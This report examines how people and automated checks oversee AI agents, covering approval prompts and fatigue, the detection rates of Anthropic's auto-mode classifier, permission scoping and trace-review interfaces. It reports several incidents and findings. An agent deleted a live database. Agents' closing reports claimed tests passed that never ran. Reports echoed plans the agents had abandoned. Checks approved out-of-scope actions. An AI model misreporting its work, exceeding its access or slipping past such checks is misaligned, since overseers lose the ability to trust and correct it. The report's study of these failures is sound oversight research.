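A company can limit an agent's spending by writing "never pay more than €10,000 a day" in its instructions or by giving it a bank account with a daily limit of €10,000. The bank's limit holds whatever the model does, but the written rule works only if the model follows it. Wang and colleagues found that 14 of the 21 products let users write policies, usually in ordinary language, and relied on the model to enforce them, even though an attacker might have manipulated it.

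Such limits must match the harm they are meant to prevent. A €5,000 cap on each payment would still let the agent make eight payments of €4,900, or €39,200 in total, so the company also needs a daily cap. Permissions should cover only the data and tools that the task requires. Wang and colleagues report that in July 2025 an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database during development work, after an overly broad configuration had given it write access.

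An approval step also needs enforcement. *Guarded Commits* (2026) makes this point about agents that write software. An agent that holds the credential for merging code into the main project can bypass the approval step, so a separate component should hold the credential and merge code only after checking for a valid approval. Similarly, the agent in the accounts department should be able to prepare a payment but have no login that could release it.

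Some mistakes do less harm because they can be undone. The company can keep earlier versions of the ledger, save emails as drafts and hold payments until four o'clock so that the clerk can check them. But restoring the ledger does not recall an email a supplier has already read. The company should also test the undo function before relying on it.

More elaborate software can check the history behind an action. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks which data went into each file. It blocks an action that would break the user's restrictions, or when the evidence is too limited to determine whether it would. They tested it on two small language models in simulated attacks, with 120 runs for each model. The monitor cut the number of runs with unauthorised effects from 52 to 6 for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other. In separate runs without an attack, completed tasks fell only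 slightly, from 104 to 100 and from 110 to 106. When the monitor's records were incomplete, however, it blocked so many actions that the agent finished only 77 per cent of legitimate tasks.

These limits take work to set up and maintain. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what it can access. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring. This is a particular problem for general-purpose agents, because users keep finding new tasks for them. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and found none that required little user effort, had formally defined rules, and enforced them without relying on an AI model's judgement.

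### A budget for the clerk's attention

Suppose the agent takes 400 actions on an ordinary day. Of these, 380 are reversible, such as matching invoices and editing the ledger, 12 are emails to suppliers and 8 are payments. If the clerk takes 30 seconds to approve each action, she spends 3 hours 20 minutes in total, but only 4 minutes on the payments. Thirty seconds is realistic, since in an experiment by Hossain and colleagues with 80 volunteers, the median decision took 16 seconds with a bare prompt and 39 seconds with a full log of the agent's steps.

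If she instead spends five minutes on each payment and one minute on each email, the total is 40 + 12 = 52 minutes. She saves almost two and a half hours and still gives each payment ten times as much time, enough to look up earlier invoices from the same supplier. She also avoids 380 routine prompts that could cause approval fatigue.

The same calculation gives a rough limit on how many agents one person can supervise, which managers would call the span of control. Eight such agents would take up almost seven hours of the clerk's day.

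This choice leaves 380 actions, or 95 per cent of the total, without any check beforehand. If the agent gets 1 per cent of them wrong, it makes about four errors a day. Those errors are reversible, but only if someone notices them. Some also lead to irreversible actions. The clerk could have corrected the misclassified invoice at any time until the second payment of €6,200 went out.

She could also audit a random 20 of the 380 actions each day. At one minute each, this would bring her total to 72 minutes. Each error would have about a 5 per cent chance of being in the sample. With four errors among the 380 actions, the chance of sampling at least one is

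1 − (360/380 × 359/379 × 358/378 × 357/377) ≈ 0.20.

Over ten working days at the same error rate, the chance rises to about 89 per cent, assuming she recognises the errors she sees. A small sample is therefore unlikely to stop a particular mistake, but it will probably reveal one that the agent keeps making. A list of actions does not show omissions, so to find skipped invoices she would have to sample the incoming email instead.

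Ghanem argues that auditing a sample of well-bounded automatic actions catches more errors than asking people to approve large numbers of actions. This is plausible, but Ghanem does not measure it. A company can collect its own evidence. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that combine people and AI, treats checking as work that needs planned time, and asks teams to record error rates, review times and wrong outputs that reviewers accepted. After a few months, these records would show whether 1 per cent was a reasonable guess.

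### How people supervise agents in practice

When Anthropic published *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* in February 2026, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. The paper reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions used it in over 40 per cent.

More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops. Anthropic interprets the two trends as people switching from approving each step to watching for trouble.

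Anthropic also examined 998,481 tool calls, or single uses of a tool, by agents that customers had built on its models. People were involved in some way in 87 per cent of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67 per cent on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. One likely reason is that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. People may therefore be least involved in the tasks where the agent has the most discretion.

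Only 0.8 per cent of the actions appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, an agent taking 400 actions a day would take about three irreversible ones, which a person could easily review. The invoice agent takes 20 a day because much of its work involves people outside the company.

The approval and interruption rates record what users did, but Anthropic's own model, Claude, judged the complexity of each task, whether a person was involved and whether an action was irreversible. For privacy reasons, the researchers could not check these judgements against the underlying data, although they tested the method on internal data where possible. In those tests, Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the 87 and 67 per cent figures are upper bounds. Claude also saw each customer's tool calls in isolation, and could not always distinguish a real action from a test or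 tell whether a harmless-looking step led to harm.

The sample also differs greatly from typical office work. Software engineering made up nearly half of the tool calls, and tasks with many file edits counted more than short ones. Code is unusually easy to test and restore, so the share of irreversible actions could be much higher in finance or customer service.

The comparison between new and experienced users also covers only people who joined after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February 2026 must have averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have differed from the others from the start. The February figures now describe an older arrangement, because Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced in August 2026 that users on several plans would no longer start with manual approval.

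### Whether more interruptions mean better oversight

Interruptions rose from 5 to 9 per cent of turns as users gained experience, but this does not by itself show that experienced users supervise agents better. Anthropic concludes only that these users are not necessarily giving up oversight and that the pattern indicates some active monitoring. The Decoder, a technology news site, stressed instead that experienced users did not intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit the figures, because the rate nearly doubled but more than 90 per cent of turns still went uninterrupted.

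The interruption rate is harder to interpret because many interruptions had little to do with catching errors. Claude classified 32 per cent as supplying missing technical context or corrections, and another 17 per cent as responses to an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much. In other cases, users already had enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task.

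Part of the rise in interruptions may come from the switch to automatic approval, because users who have turned the prompts off can't stop a bad action by refusing it and have to interrupt instead. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Fewer interventions can therefore accompany better results, at least when the agent itself improves.

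The interruption rate also isn't enough to calculate a detection rate. Suppose two people each supervise 100 turns, six of which contain an error. One interrupts five times and catches an error each time. The other interrupts more often, nine times, but supervises much worse, catching only two errors. To tell such people apart, Anthropic would need to know how many errors each user missed, and silent errors would be the hardest to count.

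Anthropic uses its findings to argue against rules that would require a person to approve every action. The clerk's 3 hours 20 minutes of prompts support that argument, since they leave little time for each payment. But the interruption data do not show that watching and interrupting would protect the company better.

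## Whether people catch dangerous actions at approval prompts

An approval prompt pauses an agent before it acts and asks the user to allow or refuse the action. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* says that in Claude Code's manual mode, prompts appear before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. The prompt protects users only if they recognise the rare action they should refuse, and most prompts give them little help. Wang and colleagues found that the typical prompt in commercial products shows one line of raw command. Some products ask only whether to allow the action, without giving any details.

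Users cannot always tell from a raw command what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a set-up script, which looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. Of the 290 reports of file damage it examines, 31 involved an uninformative prompt. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

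### Why people stop reading prompts

Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and a programmer answers 100 a day. The programmer will see a dangerous one about once every two working weeks, after approving roughly 1,000 harmless ones that looked much the same. Refusing a prompt immediately creates work, because the agent stops and the programmer has to decide what it should do instead, while a wrong approval may cause no visible trouble for weeks. Under these conditions people pay less and less attention to the prompts, which is called approval fatigue.

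Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed others, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. About 48 per cent said they read the requests carefully, 34 per cent said they skimmed them and 21 per cent said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers consider an underestimate because people were reporting on themselves. One interviewee complained that prompts defeat the purpose of a fast tool "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". But three-quarters said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges.

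### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic tested whether people stop dangerous commands and published the results in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study, which took place in an environment built for it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

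The testers blocked the command in 143 cases, or 13.6 per cent. Auto mode, the automated check that Anthropic offers in place of prompts, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. It stopped 800 that people had approved, while people stopped 6 that it allowed. The remaining combinations follow by subtraction:

| | Person blocked | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
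| Check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If either the check or the person could stop a command, the check would stop 937 and the person would stop 6 more, for a total of 943, or 89.6 per cent. The person adds 0.6 percentage points. If people had caught the 116 commands that the check missed at their overall rate, they would have stopped about 16 of them instead of 6. The commands that got past the check therefore seem to have been harder for people to catch too, which makes a person a weak backup for it.

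It also matters who has the final say. Suppose the check referred every blocked command to the person, who could release it. If people then behaved as they did in the experiment, they would release 800 of the 937, leaving only 137, or 13 per cent, blocked. People would probably take more care after a warning, but the experiment did not test that.

Testers blocked about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been quicker and less careful from the start.

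The experiment gives no false-alarm rate, but Anthropic had reported one in March for an earlier version of auto mode. Of 10,000 actions from its own employees' sessions, the check wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent. It also missed 17 per cent of 52 cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. That sample is small, but the agent had actually attempted these actions.

### How far the result applies

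People did much better in three other tests, in all of which dangerous actions were common. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. Half of the requests in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues were unsafe. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on a browser game, played over 40,000 times, in which players approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock.

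| Test | People approving each action | Share of actions that were dangerous or out of bounds | Share of those that people blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One per session | 14% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 20 volunteers with a basic prompt | 50% | 45% |
| Yan | 34 people outside software | 39% | 60% |
| scalex.dev | Players of a public game | About 34% | About 66% |

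The tests differ in too many ways for the table to isolate the effect of rarity. Some of Yan's cases were also debatable. For example, 30 of the 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which few would call harmful. The game offers a more useful comparison, because its players knew that threats were coming. They missed only 12 per cent of obviously destructive commands, while Anthropic's testers approved 86 per cent of commands that Anthropic describes as clearly dangerous. People can evidently recognise many such commands when they are looking for them. But looking for them also causes false alarms, and players blocked a routine command for clearing old build files 45 per cent of the time.

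The testers in Anthropic's experiment may have been less careful than ordinary users because they had nothing of their own to lose and were working on unfamiliar code, so they were less able to tell what belonged in it. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful.

The experiment covered only commands whose text reveals the danger. The agent's second payment of €6,200 would have looked ordinary even to a clerk who read the whole prompt. Results from the game suggest that such errors are much harder to catch. The command that players missed most often ran a script with a familiar name, and 65 per cent of players approved it even though the history above the prompt showed the script's suspicious contents.

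Anthropic was also assessing its own product, in the article that announced auto mode as the new default. The article included further evidence from real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own modes and may have used them for different work, and a model graded the harm.

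Outside firms tested auto mode too. Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to hijack agents through malicious instructions in material the agents read, and none succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode. Apollo Research tested the check with simulated attacks. It missed 12 per cent of them at first and 7 per cent after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic commissioned the Trajectory Labs evaluation and worked with Apollo on the other.

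Simon Willison, a software developer, agreed on his blog the day after the announcement that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval. But he pointed out that the check had let through 11 per cent of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation that it withstands hidden malicious instructions. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

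### Why people reject more plans than actions

Anthropic reports that in ordinary use, people approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

By itself, the 97 per cent approval rate is weak evidence that users are careless. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent. Users who refuse 3 per cent would be refusing 30 times as many actions as that reviewer, but the rate does not show whether they refuse the dangerous ones. The experiment provides evidence on this because it counted the dangerous commands that people approved.

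The contrast with plans suggests that people engage more with some decisions than with others. A plan is written in ordinary language and concerns the user's goal, which the user knows best. It also comes before the work starts, when the approach is still easy to change. A company may therefore get more human judgement by asking people about the approach than about each command.

Users who reject many plans aren't necessarily judging them well. They may reject a sound plan because they have changed their mind or want a different style of solution, and nobody counted how many of the approved plans were bad. Plans may also contain more faults than single commands. In He and colleagues' experiment on everyday tasks, people who could edit a correct plan sometimes spoiled it.

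People can also follow an agent's lead on larger questions. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts carried out a statistical analysis with Claude Code. Some choices had more than one reasonable answer, and the researchers randomly assigned which option the agent would favour. The analysts chose that option 86 per cent of the time. If they had ignored the agent, they would have agreed with it no more than about half the time. Following the agent was not necessarily a mistake, since the options were defensible, but the result gives little reason to assume that experts will resist a subtly flawed plan.

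### What an automated check can and cannot know

Auto mode, as Anthropic described it in March, lets the AI read files and edit those inside the project without review, since users can undo the edits. A second model, called a classifier, decides whether to block any other action. Its quick first stage leans towards blocking, and a slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first one flagged. The second stage cut false blocks from 8.5 to 0.4 per cent but let more dangerous actions through.

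The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that a persuasive but wrong justification cannot sway the decision, and withholds the contents of files and web pages because an attacker might plant instructions there. As a result, the classifier may lack facts it needs. For example, if the agent cancels a job by its number, the classifier's input does not show whose job it is.

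In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorised by the user. For instance, a request to "clean up" proposed code changes does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this weakness in three products, using requests that deliberately left the limits unstated. In one request, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. Under the benchmark, only the user's own files were in scope, but the agent proposed deleting a colleague's, and the permission check approved it. Under the original requests, Claude Code's check approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions (54 per cent), Qwen Code's 28 of 35 (80 per cent) and Codex's 78 of 84 (93 per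 cent).

These rates are consistent with the 89 per cent in Anthropic's experiment, which used obviously dangerous commands. By contrast, for 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, neither the request nor anything the agent had retrieved contained the rule that forbade them. More capable models did not reliably do better. When Yang and colleagues added one sentence stating the permitted scope, the checks missed only 8 to 26 per cent of the same actions and blocked fewer legitimate ones. In 384 new runs with the scope stated, the agents proposed no out-of-scope actions.

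Unlike a check, the user who made the request can say whose files it was meant to cover, although Yang and colleagues did not test whether users would apply this knowledge at a prompt. It is more useful in the instructions, where the user has to write it only once. For example, the user could instruct the invoice agent not to pay the same debt twice. The check would need access to both invoices to apply that instruction, and even then might not enforce it. In one of the runs with the scope stated, Codex's check rated 16 actions as poorly authorised but approved them anyway, usually because the damage seemed limited.

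### Designing the prompts that remain

A clerk who answered 400 prompts a day at 30 seconds each would finish her fiftieth after 25 minutes. If she then did no better than Anthropic's testers, she would catch about one dangerous action in twenty for the rest of the day. This is another reason to reserve prompts for actions that are serious or hard to reverse.

No direct evidence yet shows that fewer prompts make people more attentive. In one version of Yan's experiment, a model allowed eight of the 18 actions and referred the other ten to people, including all seven that went beyond the task. People blocked 54 per cent of those seven, compared with 60 per cent among people who were asked about all 18 actions. However, the study took about 11 minutes, which is hardly long enough for people to tire.

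Letting users set their own rules in advance did not solve the problem either. Yan let a third group choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which put off most decisions until a prompt appeared. This group blocked only about 40 per cent of the actions that exceeded the task. People in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, so a company cannot use its overseers' sense of control as evidence of protection. It should decide what it can in advance and recognise that "ask" still leaves someone to make the decision later.

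An automated first check can raise the share of dangerous actions among those a person reviews. Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous. A check that catches 89 per cent of them and wrongly blocks 0.4 per cent of the rest would block about 9 dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones. If a person reviewed only those 49, about one in five would be dangerous, instead of one in a thousand. The reviewer would not see the one dangerous action that the check missed. This estimate combines rates from two different tests.

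Some actions should have no approve button. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, Claude Code applies deny rules before its classifier runs. These rules hold even when the user has switched off other checks. Anthropic also designed the classifier never to approve sending code or secrets outside the organisation, so a user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Such rules prevent a tired person from approving most of what the check has caught.

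When auto mode blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval, or ends the run if nobody is present to answer. Repeated blocks may mean that the check is misjudging legitimate work or that the agent keeps trying to do something the user does not want. Either way, the user has a specific problem to investigate, which is a better use of their attention than another routine prompt.

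Anthropic still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production systems that customers or the business depend on. The advice is sensible, but it assumes a more careful review than testers gave in Anthropic's experiment. Turning prompts back on would recreate the conditions in which testers missed 86 per cent of dangerous commands. A company that follows the advice should set aside time for the review and give it to someone who knows the system and has not already spent hours approving routine commands.

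## Showing an agent's work so that errors can be found

Even a reviewer with enough time and knowledge depends on what the screen shows her. Most agents produce an action trace, a record of their plan, steps and stated reasons. People can check the trace for errors, but experiments published in 2026 suggest that they still miss many of them.

### What current interfaces show

*Magentic-UI*, the web agent system mentioned earlier, is an open-source research prototype from Microsoft with most of the usual features for showing an agent's work. When a user types a task, it proposes a plan of plain-language steps that the user can edit before accepting. During the run, one half of the screen lists the agent's actions under each step and the other half shows the browser it is controlling. When a step is complete, its actions collapse to keep the display short. An icon beside an action opens a matching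 screenshot. At the end, the user gets a written answer and can check it by opening the steps or asking follow-up questions. Other products add links to the web pages the agent used.

Links, full logs and stated reasons each have a weakness. Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) point out in *HANSEL* that a link may open a page without the filters and sorting the agent had applied. A full log keeps those details but makes them hard to find. Zhang and colleagues went through 96 runs of web agents by hand and found that a person needed only about 3 of the 12 steps in an average run to check the answer. The rest were home pages, scrolling, failed attempts and abandoned searches. Salerno and colleagues found in their interviews that stated reasons help only people who can keep up with them. Those reasons also may not be what drove the agent's choices.

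Summaries are quicker to read than full logs, but they omit most of what an agent did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared coding agents' closing reports with the logs of 5,115 real sessions. The typical session had 59 actions, and the typical report made four claims. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven. These omissions may be harmless if the other actions were routine file reads, but claims that no action supports are a more serious problem. One agent reported that all tests had passed, although it had only searched through the test files and never run them. Another reported uploading its changes when the log contained no such command. The researchers have no reliable figure for how often this happens, because the model they used to check claims agreed poorly with their own manual classifications. They suggest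 that interfaces flag any claimed result that no logged action verified.

They also found that the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of the work it had done. The measure is coarse, since it compares only the order of six types of action. But the result suggests that an overseer who checks the report against the plan may find that they match just when the agent has strayed.

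### Errors that people missed while supervising

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI with 12 participants each. All participants worked for a large technology company and knew something about agents.

In the opening study, each participant supervised three tasks at once. Participants left the agent's mistakes uncorrected in 1 of 9 attempts to put a Hawaiian pizza in an online basket, 5 of 10 attempts to list every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, and 10 of 12 attempts to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. These counts exclude attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults.

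The aquarium errors were small but changed the answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated one. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct total. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, although the aquarium has separate prices for residents. Only two participants noticed that, one because Magentic-UI asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. In the one failed pizza order, the participant read the log and believed that three items had been added, but the basket held only two.

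Some participants noticed a problem but did not act on it. One saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website, said this "kinda defeats the point", and decided to trust it anyway. Participants had no money at stake, and people might be more careful when they are spending their own. Still, a more detailed trace would not have helped this participant, who had already noticed the problem.

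### Three ways to summarise a run

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues next asked people to judge answers from finished runs, using summaries the researchers had made by hand. A flowchart showed the main actions as boxes joined by arrows. A citation summary explained the answer in a short text with phrases linked to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements for a correct answer, each ticked or unticked, and the agent's assumptions, such as that a family buying museum membership would bring no guests.

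| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 (92%) | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 525 seconds |

For some tasks, the researchers also accepted "insufficient information" as a correct judgement. The specification did best, but each summary came with its own set of three tasks, so easier tasks could explain its lead. Participants also took about a third longer with it. They went back to the full trace eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations, because a list of requirements gave them little idea of what the agent had done and in what order.

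### Faster checks and misplaced confidence

The researchers then built a new interface around the specification. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a red cross if the evidence contradicted it, or a yellow question mark if its status was unknown. Clicking a requirement or an assumption took the user to the relevant text and screenshot in the trace. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with this interface and four with a copy of Magentic-UI's ordinary trace. Half the answers were wrong.

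The results are given as Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual results vary. It includes a correction because small samples tend to exaggerate effects:

g = (new average − old average) ÷ standard deviation × (1 − 3 ÷ (4 × df − 1))

When participants caught an error, they took 230 seconds on average with the new interface and 271 with the old one. The standard deviation was about 62 seconds, so the standardized difference was −41 ÷ 62, or about −0.67. The 26 results came from two separate groups, so df is 26 − 2 = 24, and the correction brings the difference to −0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. This medium effect means that participants took 15 per cent less time.

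Accuracy rose only from 73 to 77 per cent (g = 0.18), and the published averages imply that the whole gain came from fewer false alarms. Participants wrongly rejected two of the 24 right answers with the ordinary trace and none with the new interface. They caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54 per cent) with both interfaces.

The more worrying result is that participants who missed an error were more confident with the new interface. Their average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 7, rose from 3.6 with the ordinary trace to 4.8 (g = 0.85). With the ordinary trace, people were noticeably less confident when they accepted a wrong answer (3.6) than when they accepted a right one (5.0). With the new interface, they were about equally confident in both cases (4.8 and 4.7). A company that sent low-confidence approvals to a second reviewer would therefore have found some of the mistakes with the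 ordinary trace, but probably few with the new interface. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an experiment on silent errors in code, likewise takes separate measures of how thorough people think they were and whether they fixed the defect.

The green ticks may be part of the cause. The researchers wrote the annotations by hand but based them on the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met received a tick. A finished product would probably use a model to generate the ticks, and that model could make further mistakes.

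With 12 participants, all of these estimates are rough. The 95 per cent confidence interval for accuracy runs from −0.52 to 0.94, so the new interface could have made people moderately less accurate or much more accurate. The interval for speed runs from −1.54 to 0.12, and the one for confidence in missed errors from about zero to 1.88. These last two intervals are also less reliable because some of the answers behind them came from the same person. Studies of this size are a poor way to rank designs, but they are useful for discovering how people go wrong. Six invented youth prices in 12 attempts, for example, are a real problem even though the exact rate is uncertain.

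A larger experiment had broadly similar results. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, had 48 people supervise agents on live websites under four strategies. The choice of strategy more reliably affected how often people encountered problematic actions than whether they corrected the ones they could see. Plan-based strategies were associated with fewer problematic actions, but people's success at stopping them did not improve as much. Interviews and comments suggested that people stepped in when they could recognise that their judgement was needed.

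### Why a reasonable process persuades

In the comparison of summaries, people who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process looked sensible. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". Another thought they could have followed a similar process themselves.

A run with a mistake in its details usually has the same outline as a correct one. "Find the prices, multiply by four visits, compare with the annual pass" describes both the correct aquarium calculation and the one with an invented youth price. Suppose 30 per cent of an agent's answers are wrong, and the outline looks sensible in 95 per cent of correct runs and 90 per cent of wrong ones. After seeing a sensible outline, a reviewer should lower the estimated chance of an error only from 30 to 29 per cent. Participants seem to have treated the outline as much stronger evidence than that.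 This would explain why they did worst on wrong answers with the flowchart, which shows little but the outline.

Evidence on the screen can persuade in the same way. One participant accepted a wrong answer because the display showed support for every criterion they could think of. People also tended to check what was easy, such as the arithmetic, and missed the error elsewhere.

People can make the same mistake with a plan before a run. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. In the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, however, agents abandoned an average of 28 per cent of their planned steps. Departing from a plan is often sensible, and in these sessions it did not predict whether developers later had to correct the code.

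Hiding the agent's process would not solve this, because people also use the process to find errors. One participant rejected a wrong answer after noticing that the agent had never checked whether a reviewer had a child, as the task required. An outline of the agent's steps is enough to reveal this kind of omission, but not a step that was done badly.

Some newer displays mark failures in the trace. In an example from *From Watching to Steering* (2026), a user clicks three error markers and finds a search tool that had reached its usage limit, a command with too much input, and an invalid tool call. These markers save time when reviewing a long run, but they cover only failures the software has already detected, so the agent's second payment of €6,200 would have no marker.

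### When the standard of correctness moves

Users also change their minds about what a correct result is. In the supervision study, several added items to their food order after seeing the menu. One noticed that the agent had found only five of the six tuna recipes it was supposed to find, but decided that five was "probably good enough". Of the three people who realised that the aquarium's prices varied by day, one wanted to use the average price, one the highest and one the weekend price.

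Users often change a request because they have learned something. They can't choose between weekday and weekend prices, for example, until they know that the prices differ. But changing a request can also hide a failure. If a user asks for all the recipes and later settles for most of them, a missing recipe no longer counts as an error, and the user may never ask why the agent missed it. An interface could keep the original request visible and record each change, so that users relax a requirement deliberately.

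Listing an agent's assumptions helps users notice choices that nobody made on purpose. For example, whether the agent assumed that the user lived in Washington State depended on the website's layout. It consistently assumed so on the Seattle Children's Museum site, which listed all its prices on one page, and consistently assumed otherwise on the aquarium's site, where residents must tick a box. Asking about every such choice would exhaust the user, so Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues favour showing the less important ones without interrupting. Their participants also wanted to edit the assumptions and have the agent act on the change, which the test version could not do.

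### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Early experiments often found that explaining an AI system's advice did not stop people from following it when it was wrong. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues argued that this was because people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit. In five experiments, 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's route easy to check. People have little reason to use an explanation that takes as much effort to check as the original task.

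HANSEL applies this idea to web agents. It picks out the pages the agent relied on, reopens them with the same filters and searches, and highlights the evidence. In one example, a user who wanted a flat in Detroit can see that the agent searched in Highland Park, and can correct the location on the page. Fourteen people each judged eight answers, half of which were wrong. Their correct judgements took 130 seconds on average with HANSEL and 168 with an ordinary display of the answer and its links. They also reported less effort with HANSEL. They judged 46 of 56 answers correctly with HANSEL and 42 of 56 without it, too small a difference to show that accuracy improved.

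Another interface saved even more time on a simpler task. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) asked eight people questions about agents' runs, such as where the time had gone or which files the agent had produced. With the interface, they took 90 seconds per question instead of 145 and answered 93 per cent correctly instead of 80. But unlike these people, an overseer looking for a silent error does not know what to look up.

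Displays built from an agent's evidence also omit anything the agent overlooked. HANSEL's software found 86 per cent of the pages that human annotators considered relevant, but it searches only the pages the agent visited. For the second payment, the agent's evidence would be the corrected invoice and the purchase order. Both are genuine and support paying, but the clerk needs the first invoice, which the agent did not use in its decision.

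### Showing uncertainty

An AI system can make people more careful by expressing doubt. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim and colleagues gave 404 people medical questions, some with answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and were more accurate overall, though they still followed some wrong answers. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

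However, signals of doubt have to point to the parts that are likely to need changing. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2025), Vasconcelos and colleagues tested highlights in AI-written code with 30 programmers. Highlighting the words to which the model had given a low probability was no better than highlighting nothing. Highlighting the parts that a separate model predicted a programmer would be most likely to edit helped people work faster and make more precise changes. A model can give a low probability to a variable name because another name is equally good, and a high probability to a line that contains a bug.

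Agents may help users more by stating what is missing than by giving a general level of confidence. For example, "Youth price not found, estimated from the adult price" shows the user what to look up, unlike "80 per cent confident". One participant in the comparison of summaries preferred the specification because it showed what the agent could not find. The yellow question mark in the later interface had the same purpose, but Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues did not test it separately.

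Neither kind of warning would appear if the agent treated the corrected invoice as new. The screen could still show that the agent had looked for a payment under that invoice number and found none. A clerk who knows that suppliers reissue invoices could see that this check was not enough.

### Committing to a judgement first

People who see a recommendation before forming their own view tend to stay close to it, an effect called anchoring. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and two colleagues tested three ways to prevent this with 199 people who were choosing ingredients for healthier meals. One design asked people to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, another showed it only on request, and the third made them wait for it. Together, the designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation immediately. People gave the worst ratings to the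 designs that worked best. Those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more from the designs than others did.

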